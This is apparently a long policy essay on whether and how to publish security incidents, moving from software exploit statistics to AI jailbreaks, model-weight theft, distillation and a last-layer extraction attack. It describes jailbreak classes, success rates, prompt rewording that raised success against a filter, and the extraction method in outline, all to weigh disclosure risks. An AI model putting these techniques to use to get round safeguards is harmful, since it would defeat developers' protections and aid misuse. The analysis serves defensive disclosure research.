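Records from the security company VulnCheck suggest that attacks on software flaws often begin after publication, though some begin earlier. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 884 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. Attackers had exploited 28.96% of them on or before the day they were listed in CVE, the standard public catalogue, up from 23.6% in 2024. For the other 71%, the first evidence came after that date. Garrity acknowledged in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*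 (2026) that the catalogue date is an imperfect substitute for the day of disclosure.

Another measure is the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. According to Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), the median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0, and the mean from 61.0 days to 28.5. These times include the time CISA took to notice and confirm an attack, so the attacks themselves came sooner, and some of the drop may be due to CISA working faster.

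In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, while it was still a zero-day, and three more exploited it after Microsoft released patches in late July, according to Help Net Security. Secrecy would not have kept the method from the first two groups. The other three may have learned it from the patch, public reports or other criminals, but the dates alone are not enough to tell which.

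Few published flaws lead to known attacks. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws added to the catalogue in that period. The online version, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), shows that this ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023. The ratio fell because the catalogue grew faster than the number of exploited flaws, which rose 10% from the previous six months. Rapid7 reports a different trend for newly disclosed flaws rated as serious. It confirmed that 146 were exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

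There are more flaws to exploit now, so the rising totals do not show that publishing any one flaw has become more dangerous. But when attackers want to use a newly published method, defenders now seem to have days to respond, rather than the weeks that Arora and colleagues' figures suggested.

### Exploits written by AI

A patch can reveal a flaw to anyone who compares the old program with the new one. This used to take considerable skill, although researchers have long been automating it. Bilge and Dumitras cite a 2008 paper by Brumley and colleagues titled *Automatic patch-based exploit generation is possible*. An AI model that can read code and advisories, the public notices that describe a flaw, could let many more people do this.

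People already use AI systems to write exploits for published flaws. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 flaws catalogued in 2025, and the number of flaws that had an exploit in the year they were published rose by 16.5%. The company associates much of the growth with AI-generated demonstration code, some of which does not work or is misleading. A count of exploits therefore overstates what attackers gained. Even so, attackers who can test code quickly lose little by trying exploits that do not work.

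People also use AI to find new flaws, and attackers have so far exploited few of these. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws found with AI tools, which is close to the rate for flaws in general. This figure reflects which flaws attackers choose, and does not measure how well AI can turn a patch into an attack. Some of the flaws may also be too recent for attacks on them to have become known.

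AI is also unlikely to explain most of the fall in Google's average. The average fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 64 days of that drop had occurred by 2024, when AI systems were much weaker at this kind of work. The danger from AI-built exploits lies more in the future, because N, the number of attackers able to use a report, will grow if models can supply the code that a report leaves out.

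Attackers can also exploit flaws without published code. According to VulnCheck, about a third of the 2025 flaws used by ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment, still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. The company first identified 56.4% of the flaws in that group through attacks already under way. These gangs were writing exploits themselves or obtaining them privately, so withholding working material would have done little to stop them.

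### Imitation after news coverage

The software figures concern people who already want to attack something and need a way to do it. News coverage might also influence whether someone wants to act at all. Researchers have studied this by looking for imitation after reports of suicides and mass shootings, and they still dispute whether mass shootings spread in this way.

Applying any such research to incident reports requires separating two effects. Coverage might increase the total number of acts, whatever their method, or a description of the method might lead people who would have acted anyway to use that method. For example, suppose that a city has 100 burglaries a month, 20 of them through skylights, and that a newspaper then runs a detailed story about a skylight burglar.

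| The following month | All burglaries | Through skylights | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 110 | 22 | The coverage encouraged burglary in general |
| Outcome B | 100 | 30 | Burglars changed their method |
| Outcome C | 110 | 30 | The story recruited new burglars who copied it |

A study that counted only skylight burglaries would treat B and C as the same, although the story caused no extra burglaries in B. Even C leaves doubt about whether the coverage or the method detail had the effect, because the two arrived together. To separate them, a researcher would need similar events that newspapers covered just as heavily without describing the method. Such events are hard to find because the most shocking ones tend to get both the most coverage and the most detail.

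Imitation is also harder to detect in mass shootings because there are far fewer cases to count than in burglary or hacking. Rare events often fall close together by chance, so three shootings in a fortnight would look like imitation even if the second and third attackers had not heard of the first.

An editor can prevent the harm by removing the method from a report only if the method is what causes it. In that case, a newspaper could still report everything else about the event, including who was at fault. If the coverage itself causes the harm, a calmer headline might do more good.

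### What carries over to AI incidents

The software evidence applies best to flaws that criminals want to exploit in products that someone can repair. The nearest AI equivalent is a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot, but two features of the software results probably do not transfer even to that case.

One difference is that a software patch can itself inform attackers, because the vendor has to send it to every user, including any who are criminals. When Larkfield corrects a classifier on its own computers, nobody outside receives a copy to compare with the old one. Attackers can still probe the changed system, but that gives them much less information. The honeypot study's finding that attacks came sooner for patched flaws is therefore weak evidence that Larkfield's repair would help its attackers.

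Arora and colleagues concluded that attackers keep exploiting a vulnerability after a patch is released because many users do not install it. Larkfield's repair can protect all its customers at once because they have nothing to install. Open-weight models are the exception, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The software evidence is too optimistic for AI in one respect. In Mitra and Ransbotham's study, attacks ended sooner under full disclosure because defenders could block them. An AI developer may block one jailbreak without fixing the model's underlying weakness. If variants of the jailbreak still work, publication could cause the same early rise in attacks without making them end sooner.

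Selection effects would be at least as serious for AI. The software studies can draw on a public catalogue that includes thousands of flaws nobody is known to have attacked, which is how Arora and colleagues could find that 284 of their 328 flaws attracted no attacks. Without those cases, a researcher would see only the publications that were followed by attacks. Collections of AI incident reports are not drawn from a comparable catalogue, so researchers can learn little from them about how often attackers ignore a published method.

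No AI dataset comparable with the software records is publicly available. Such a dataset would need a common identifier for each incident or technique, the date on which each level of detail became public, and counts of attempts before and after that date. Developers hold much of the data. A company that runs its own model could search its stored logs for uses of a technique before and after its publication, and so avoid the change of measure that weakens Bilge and Dumitras's result. The logs would also include failed attempts, which most crime statistics miss. However, they would omit attempts on competitors' models or on open-weight models that people run themselves, and the company might be reluctant to publish its findings. If several developers counted the same techniques over the same weeks, they could capture some of the attempts missing from any one company's logs.

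Even a complete dataset of this kind would mainly describe jailbreaks and other misuse. Someone who steals model weights may run the copy where nobody keeps a log. Announcing a dangerous capability is closer to news coverage, because it may persuade someone to try without teaching them how. The best software evidence is all about attackers, so it has very little bearing on whether publishing details of a loss-of-control event is dangerous, since such an event may involve no attacker whose conduct a report could change.

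## Publishing jailbreaks

A jailbreak of a hosted chatbot is the AI incident most like a software flaw, but the two still differ in ways that affect what a researcher can safely publish and when.

### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

A jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next, because a chatbot generates text partly at random, whereas a software exploit that works on one copy of a program will usually work on every identical copy. If a prompt succeeds on 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% after 10 attempts and 95% after 60. A low success rate therefore protects people only if the developer notices the repeated attempts and closes the account. A journalist who tries a jailbreak once and gets a refusal has learned very little about whether it works. A useful report gives the number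 of attempts, the version of the model and what counted as a success, and it can do so without printing the prompt.

A jailbreak written for one company's model often works on others, whereas a bug in one company's program rarely affects a competitor's unless they share code. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested other companies' models with prompts that internet users had designed for ChatGPT. The most effective prompts got answers to forbidden questions 91% of the time from Google's PaLM 2 and 95% of the time from Vicuna, an open-weight model. A fix by one developer is therefore not enough to make publication safe. The security newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". A researcher who wants to publish should first test other leading models and warn the developers of any that fail. Some developers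 will be hard to warn. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that 36% of 264 vendors offered no channel for reports.

The developer of a hosted model can often block a particular jailbreak within days or weeks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually implement a fix once they know about a jailbreak. They also quote Google's contrary view that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They may mean a block on one technique, while Google may mean a cure for the underlying weakness. Once a jailbreak is blocked, the exact prompt is fairly safe to publish if it doesn't work elsewhere. The method is riskier to publish because it gives attackers a starting point for variants. Anyone who wants to call a jailbreak fixed should try a few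 variants first.

Developers cannot patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so researchers cannot hold back a jailbreak until those copies are fixed. However, publishing the jailbreak gives little help to people who can already remove the model's safeguards. The bigger danger is that the same prompt may also work on a far more capable hosted model, and the person who found it may not have checked.

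### Existence, class, method and prompt

Larkfield could also name the class of jailbreak, which reveals more than announcing that one exists but less than describing the method. If its user asked the model to answer as a fictional character, Larkfield could say that the jailbreak used role play without describing the character, explaining how the conversation developed, or printing the prompt.

Announcing that a new model has been jailbroken now gives attackers almost no new information, because they can already assume that it can be. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. Naming the class of jailbreak adds little when the class is as old as role play, but more when it is new or when an old one has unexpectedly started working again.

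The hard decision is whether to publish the method, because attackers and other developers can both use it to write their own prompts. Publishing the original prompt does little for defenders, because Larkfield can send it privately to anyone who needs it to test a fix.

### How public prompts spread and how long they last

The most detailed study of jailbreak prompts in circulation covers ChatGPT's first year. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, on Discord, on prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. They grouped the prompts by similar wording into 131 families. About nine in ten families were small, and an average of two accounts shared each one over 42 days. The few large families lasted 208 days on average, with 24 accounts sharing each one across seven sources. They suggest that people kept sharing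 the prompts that worked and dropped the others.

Five prompts succeeded at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for more than 240 days. The researchers ran their main tests on fixed versions of the models from March 2023, so the result shows that people could still find the prompt, but not that it kept working for 240 days. The forbidden questions covered legal advice and political lobbying as well as malware, and the models often answered the milder ones without any jailbreak.

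When Shen and colleagues tested the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, 71% of the jailbreak prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. OpenAI had apparently added a safeguard without announcing it. But when the researchers changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%. The safeguard seems to have blocked familiar wording much more reliably than reworded versions of the same idea.

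Those models are long obsolete, and newer ones resist for longer. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes models whose jailbreak times rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, although every system was eventually jailbroken. The security firm 0DIN also found that far fewer known jailbreaks worked on Claude Fable 5 than on an older model. Yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. The ideas in a prompt may therefore stay useful for years, even if the prompt itself soon stops working.

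None of these newer results measures how long a prompt kept working after someone posted it. An editor would need that information to choose a safe publication date with any confidence.

### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic had already acknowledged that Fable 5's safeguards could fail. According to CNAS, the model's accompanying documentation recorded that AISI had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

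Less than 48 hours after Claude Fable 5 launched, an anonymous jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have bypassed its safeguards, as Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026) reported. Pliny also described the techniques. @IT's *Claude Fable 5が早速脱獄される ある研究者が検証結果を公開* (2026) reported on 15 June that there was no confirmed case of anyone using Fable 5 in a real cyberattack, and that Anthropic had not responded in detail to Pliny's claim.

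Anthropic attributes the government's action to a separate report from Amazon. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had jailbroken the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. A Commerce Department directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model anywhere. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Users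 had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and trained a new classifier to block the technique. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

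### Two accounts of severity

On the day of the directive, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the finding as a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence, but that the company had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis for the directive. In the demonstration the company had seen, Fable 5 identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

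The government published much less. According to CNAS, the administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access.

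Both accounts could be accurate, because they concern different questions. Anthropic asked whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report, and found that several less capable ones could. The government seems to have been more worried about what else Fable 5 might do, since it had Mythos's underlying abilities. Anthropic's finding doesn't settle whether the jailbreak could also give access to those abilities.

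Anthropic answers that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work and exposed no ability unique to Mythos. This may well be right, but to check it, an outsider would need to know whether Amazon's researchers had tried the technique on more dangerous tasks and how often it had failed. None of the public accounts included this information.

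Anthropic also added to its own account on 30 June, disclosing that in one case Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Its 12 June statement had not mentioned this. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, so the omitted detail may have made little difference to the severity. But readers on 12 June could not have known that anything was missing.

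No reader of the report was obviously neutral either. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that the company does not share the details of such discussions with governments. Amazon had also invested roughly $13 billion in Anthropic, according to the Miami Herald, which makes its motives hard to guess. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders normally ask. She is the closest to an independent witness, but Anthropic shared the report with her. According to Anthropic's summary, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

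A one-page summary without the prompts could have improved on this by reporting how many vulnerabilities the model found, how many of them were already public, how many attempts the researchers made and whether the technique had failed on harder tasks. Such a page would have been almost useless to an attacker if Moussouris is right. If the government is right, it would have confirmed that the jailbreak was worth pursuing without explaining how to do it.

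### What researchers publish and hold back

AISI tends to publish overall results and keep individual weaknesses private. Before the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, it reported that all five models it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but it withheld their names, according to TechRadar's *AI guardrails can be easily beaten, even if you don't mean to*. Attackers therefore had to find the weakest model themselves. But customers couldn't tell which model to avoid, and its developer was under no particular pressure to improve it.

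AISI also works privately with developers, as it explains in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which led OpenAI to change its products, enforcement and classifiers. AISI's testers could use versions of the models that did not refuse requests and read the reasoning of the system that monitored for misuse. A full report on even one weakness could therefore reveal how the defences work as well as how they failed.

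AISI is more open about general methods. In February 2026 it announced an automated way of developing universal jailbreaks, which it believes was the first automated attack to defeat one of Anthropic's classifier systems. Human testers had fully succeeded against that system only once in over 3,700 hours. AISI described the announcement as part of its responsible disclosure process, and a public research paper explains the technique. The best argument for publishing is that a method effective against several companies' defences concerns more developers than AISI could easily warn in private, but the same breadth makes the method attractive to a skilled attacker.

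Academic researchers have to consider whether the prompts are already public. Shen and colleagues released a collection of prompts that internet users had already posted, which is easier to defend than releasing a new one. The release still carries some risk, because their tests separated the prompts that worked from hundreds of others that might not. They also reported their findings to five organisations, only one of which had acknowledged them by the time they submitted the paper.

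In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a new universal jailbreak to xAI, now called SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The article he later wrote with Gleave describes the exchange but leaves out the prompt and the instructions. The instructions would be dangerous even if the jailbreak had stopped working, so a researcher has to treat a model's answers as a separate hazard from the prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality rules that cover full prompts and harmful answers but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay.

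Pliny publishes far more. According to Infobae, which cites *Time* magazine, Pliny began sharing techniques publicly after several companies had ignored private warnings. Developers that ignore private reports give other researchers a reason to publish too. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* describes a joint blog post in which AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre welcomed programmes for reporting jailbreaks but left open how public those programmes should be.

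### Do attackers already know?

People who publish jailbreaks often argue that attackers already know the methods, and some do. Antonia Jülich, a Cambridge researcher, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports from her study that Islamic State has offered jailbreak training since 2023 and has taught Boko Haram commanders in Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* adds that foreign trainers held repeated in-person sessions, including one for around 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Leaving a method out of a research paper would not have stopped this training.

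But the trainers had to travel to the camps with laptops, which they probably wouldn't have done if the commanders could easily have found a reliable jailbreak on their own. Forum users also had trouble finding reliable jailbreaks in 2023. Shen and colleagues found that commenters often discussed whether shared prompts worked at all, and that 79% of the accounts posting jailbreaks did so only once.

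When a respected institute names a jailbreak method, the model it works on and its success rate, attackers have good reason to believe the method works. They can also skip many failed attempts, each of which would have given the developer another chance to notice them and close their account. But outsiders need the success rate, among other figures, to judge how severe the jailbreak is. A researcher can usually publish the rate and the class of jailbreak, and withhold the method until the affected developers have blocked it.

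Publicity also hurts attackers. One family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and Shen and colleagues found users asking one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Those users evidently expected their prompts to stop working once exposed. This is a strong argument for telling the developer about a method, but a private report can do that just as well if the developer acts on it.

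The argument that attackers already know about a jailbreak is a good reason to publish that it exists, and usually its class. If someone gives the same reason for publishing a method that still works on a current model, it is fair to ask where attackers could have found that method already tested. A few similar prompts on a forum, among hundreds that no longer work, would be weak evidence that attackers already know it.

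## Publishing thefts of model weights and break-ins at AI developers

A developer can often block a jailbreak, but it cannot recall stolen model weights, so reporting a theft cannot undo it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, explains that a stolen copy is so valuable because the thief pays only to run the model, not to train it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

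If someone copied Larkfield's weights, the benefit of publishing would have to come mostly from preventing thefts at other developers. Suppose the thief got in through a cloud service that Larkfield and four other AI companies use. Those four could check their own accounts if someone told them.

A report on a theft may give away four things.

- The route in. Other developers need to know this if they share the weakness, but until they have fixed it, another thief can use the same information against them.
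- What detection missed. If Larkfield admits that it noticed the theft only when its model appeared on a forum, readers learn that it failed to spot a very large file transfer. Companies with similar monitoring may have the same blind spot.
- Where the copies are. A link to a copy gives readers the weights themselves, which is about as dangerous as a report can get. The only defenders who need the link are those trying to have the copy removed.
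- That the attempt paid off. A thief may not be sure that the files are complete, and a buyer has even less reason to trust them. If Larkfield confirms the theft, it vouches for the goods.

Larkfield could still tell the public which model the thief took, when the theft happened and what the model can do, without revealing the route the thief used, the gap in detection or the location of any copy. It could hardly avoid confirming that the theft succeeded if it reported honestly.

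### No confirmed theft of a complete leading model

As of late November 2026, no developer of a leading model appears to have publicly confirmed that intruders broke in and copied its complete weights. RAND counted one case, "arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited news reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Meta had already given LLaMA's weights to outside researchers, so getting them didn't require a break-in at the company.

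The closest recent case is Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. In early October 2026 it disclosed that someone had used its internal credentials to get into customer accounts. On 9 November it added that the intruder had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that the company's list of compromised data includes model weights. "Incomplete" could mean that customers had not finished training the models, or that the intruder did not get all the files. Fireworks also serves open-weight models, so some of what the intruder took may already have been public.

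On 24 October an intruder also reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the workspace company Notion heard of the incident on 2 November but did not learn until 6 November that the intruders might have accessed its customers' data.

Another Fireworks customer, the coding company Cursor, had given Fireworks an access key. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that an attacker used the exposed key to copy Cursor data containing further credentials, and on 29 October planted a malicious software extension that up to 5,000 people received. Cursor could have cancelled the key after a one-line private warning, without knowing how anyone had got into Fireworks, so an early warning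 is much more useful to companies in its position than a detailed one.

Small details can still help an intruder. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes how a small group got access to a restricted Anthropic model in 2026. They reportedly found it partly by using Anthropic's naming habits, which they knew from an earlier breach at the contractor Mercor. They used the model, which is different from copying its weights. Although their information came from stolen data rather than a published report, the episode is a good reason to leave file names and system layouts out of public incident reports.

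### OpenAI's fifteen months of silence

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from an employee forum. The hacker did not reach the company's core AI systems, according to the New York Times report summarised in Slashdot's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets*. OpenAI told its staff and board that April. It did not tell the public or the FBI, Fortune (2024) reported. The public learned of the intrusion from the New York Times on 4 July 2024, about fifteen months after the staff did.

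OpenAI executives reportedly didn't call law enforcement because they believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* adds that no training data, algorithms or customer data was believed to have been exposed, so OpenAI may have felt it had nobody outside the company to warn.

Neither point concerns information hazards. OpenAI could have announced that an intruder had read technical discussions on a staff forum. The announcement would have given a would-be thief almost nothing useful, and it would have given other developers a reason to protect their own staff forums. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of the know-how behind an AI system is simple enough to pass on in a brief exchange, so such discussions can be valuable. Once an outsider has learned this know-how, it cannot be taken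 back, and the same is true of a copy of the weights.

Because OpenAI stayed silent, outsiders also could not question the belief that no government was involved. Inside the company, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, wrote to the board after the breach that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. Much faster disclosure is possible. Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, detected an intrusion and announced it the same week in *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

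### The spread of LLaMA

Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers it approved case by case. In March 2023 someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and copies spread quickly through file-sharing networks, as CyberScoop reported. Meta did not deny the leak when Vice asked, but it refused to tell The Verge whether the files were genuine or where they had come from. In a public statement, Meta acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers, but did not explain why it would not confirm the leak.

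One good reason would have been to avoid vouching for the files. That would have achieved very little in this case, because many people outside Meta already had the original. One of them, Matthew Di Ferrante, compared the leaked version with the official one and told The Verge that they matched. If a company had never shared a model, outsiders would have no original to compare with a leaked copy. The developer's confirmation would then be much more useful to a buyer, although a buyer could also test the model's abilities directly.

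Readers of news stories that named 4chan learned where to start looking for the leaked weights. That probably made little difference once copies were widespread, but it could matter in the first few hours after a leak, when there may be only one link and a website might still agree to remove it. A reporter who finds the link can describe the leak without naming the site.

### Copying a model through its interface

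A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weights, through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This is a normal way for developers to make smaller versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

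Anthropic published the companies' names, the numbers, the abilities each company was after and the general kinds of evidence used to identify them. It shared technical indicators, the specific traces that help a defender recognise an operation, only with other AI developers, cloud providers and the relevant authorities. Anthropic said it was publishing to make the evidence "available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but gave no reason for restricting the indicators. The likely reason is that anyone who saw their own traces on a public list would change them. These companies could probably do so quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

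Even the general description may have shown the accused companies where they had been careless, but Anthropic had to give some basis for such a serious accusation. Readers still cannot check the accusation without the restricted evidence. Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations.

Anthropic had an interest in publishing, even though companies often have an interest in hiding their failures. The company argued in its post that the copying strengthened the case for American export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. Its account may still be true, but this interest is a reason to want someone independent to examine the indicators.

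A joint report released by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) on 20 November finds that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It recommends sharing threat information. The report also has a classified annex, so the public may again be seeing a conclusion without all the evidence.

A developer can change its interface to make copying harder, so researchers who find a weakness there can wait for a fix before publishing the details. The company Xint recently reported such a weakness at OpenAI, which let researchers move records of a model's reasoning from one model to another. Townsend explains in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (2026) that this could have made distillation cheaper.

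### Publishing an attack that recovers part of a model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered some of the weights of models that OpenAI ran on its own computers. They sent ordinary queries and analysed the numerical scores that came back.

The attack depends on the shape of a language model's last layer. At each step, the model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers. The last layer multiplies that list by a grid of weights to produce l scores, one for each word or word fragment that could come next. In typical models, h is a few thousand and l is tens of thousands. However many lists of scores a researcher collects, at most h are independent, and the rest are combinations of those. The researcher can therefore find h by collecting lists until every new one is a combination of earlier ones. Further analysis recovers the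 grid itself, up to a mathematical transformation that the researcher cannot undo.

The attack recovered the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to deeper layers and no immediate practical use for the recovered layer. The result mattered because nobody had extracted such precise information from a commercial language model before.

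The researchers got OpenAI's permission before extracting any weights, confirmed the results with the company and then deleted the data. They told every service they knew to be vulnerable, and sent advance copies of the paper to others that might be vulnerable to a variant. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces before the paper came out. The paper described the full method, variants that would work against more restricted interfaces, and possible defences.

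The researchers published the value of h for three models that OpenAI had retired, since it could no longer do any harm. At OpenAI's request, they withheld it for the GPT-3.5 models, and they chose not to extract the last layer of those models at all, to protect the weights. This reverses the usual order, in which the method is more sensitive than the effects. The interface changes had made the method less useful, but publishing h would still have revealed the secret size of a model in service.

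Carlini and colleagues defend publishing by arguing that the flaw existed whether or not anyone reported it, and that attackers would probably have found it too. People say this about almost every flaw, but Carlini and colleagues had some evidence, because another research group had independently discovered the same weakness at about the same time. That group was also made up of experts, so its discovery is weak evidence of what an ordinary criminal could have done. The risk from publishing was small in any case, because the fixes were in place and attackers had so little to gain from one layer.

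Their approach works only if there are few enough companies to contact. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) describes a way to discover the settings a company uses to turn a model's probabilities into text. The researchers tested the attack only on their own systems. They judged that too many companies were building products on such models to warn each one privately, so they told everyone at once and discussed countermeasures in the same paper. That choice is reasonable when a company's settings are at risk, but it would be much harder to defend if the same number of companies could lose their weights.

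### RAND's public list of attacks

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories that range from stolen passwords to bribery and military takeover. It also estimates how feasible each is for five types of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and national security officials.

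RAND published the categories so that companies and policymakers could share an understanding of how a company's precautions translate into actual security. Without a common list, a government has little choice but to accept a company's own view of the threats it faces, and a threat that one security team overlooks could affect people far outside the company. RAND also acknowledges that companies hold some security information they cannot responsibly share.

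The list probably helps defenders more than attackers. Most security experts already know most of the attacks on it, and criminals or governments have used the vast majority of them. A complete list is also more useful to a company, which has to consider every route, than to a thief, who needs only one that works. Naming a category such as bribery gives little help to someone trying to bribe an engineer.

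The feasibility scores are more sensitive because they could point an attacker towards the most promising options. But they describe an average technology company with only basic security, so they do not identify a weak point at any particular AI developer. They can also help companies decide what security to spend money on, because they separate the attacks that almost anyone could attempt from eight that are probably feasible only for the more capable attackers.

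RAND says that even some senior security experts are unfamiliar with certain tools or assume they are impossible, so an attacker might also learn something from those entries. The states most able to use such tools are the least likely to need to learn about them from RAND, and a weaker attacker would still have to obtain the tool and get it into the building. This is an argument about who is likely to benefit, since nobody has measured whether the study led to or prevented any thefts. RAND evidently still thinks the approach is sound, because its 2026 study of technical know-how lists 44 attacks in the same way.

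A company's report on a real theft is more dangerous than RAND's list because it shows that a particular route worked against a particular target. But it also provides the sort of evidence RAND lacked. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND warns that relying on detected attacks leads people to underestimate how common and feasible advanced attacks are. If a developer keeps a theft entirely secret, other companies have to plan their defences using an incomplete record of attacks.

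## Announcing that a model has a dangerous capability

A developer that finds a dangerous capability while testing its own model can warn people about it without describing how to use it. The warning can still do harm if it changes what criminals try.

### What attackers can learn without a method

A crime looks worthwhile to an attacker when p × G is greater than c, where p is the attacker's estimate of the chance of success, G is the value of success, and c is the cost of an attempt. Suppose a break-in would take a gang $20,000 worth of work and earn it $200,000 if it succeeded. The attempt looks worthwhile only if the gang thinks its chance of success is above 10%, so a gang that guesses 4% won't try. If Larkfield then announces that its new model broke into a well-defended test network unaided, the gang may raise its guess to 15% and start work. The announcement can therefore increase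 N, the number of attackers in the earlier estimate, even if it includes no instructions.

An exaggerated announcement could attract the gang as effectively as an accurate one, although the gang would be more likely to fail if it relied on the exaggerated claim.

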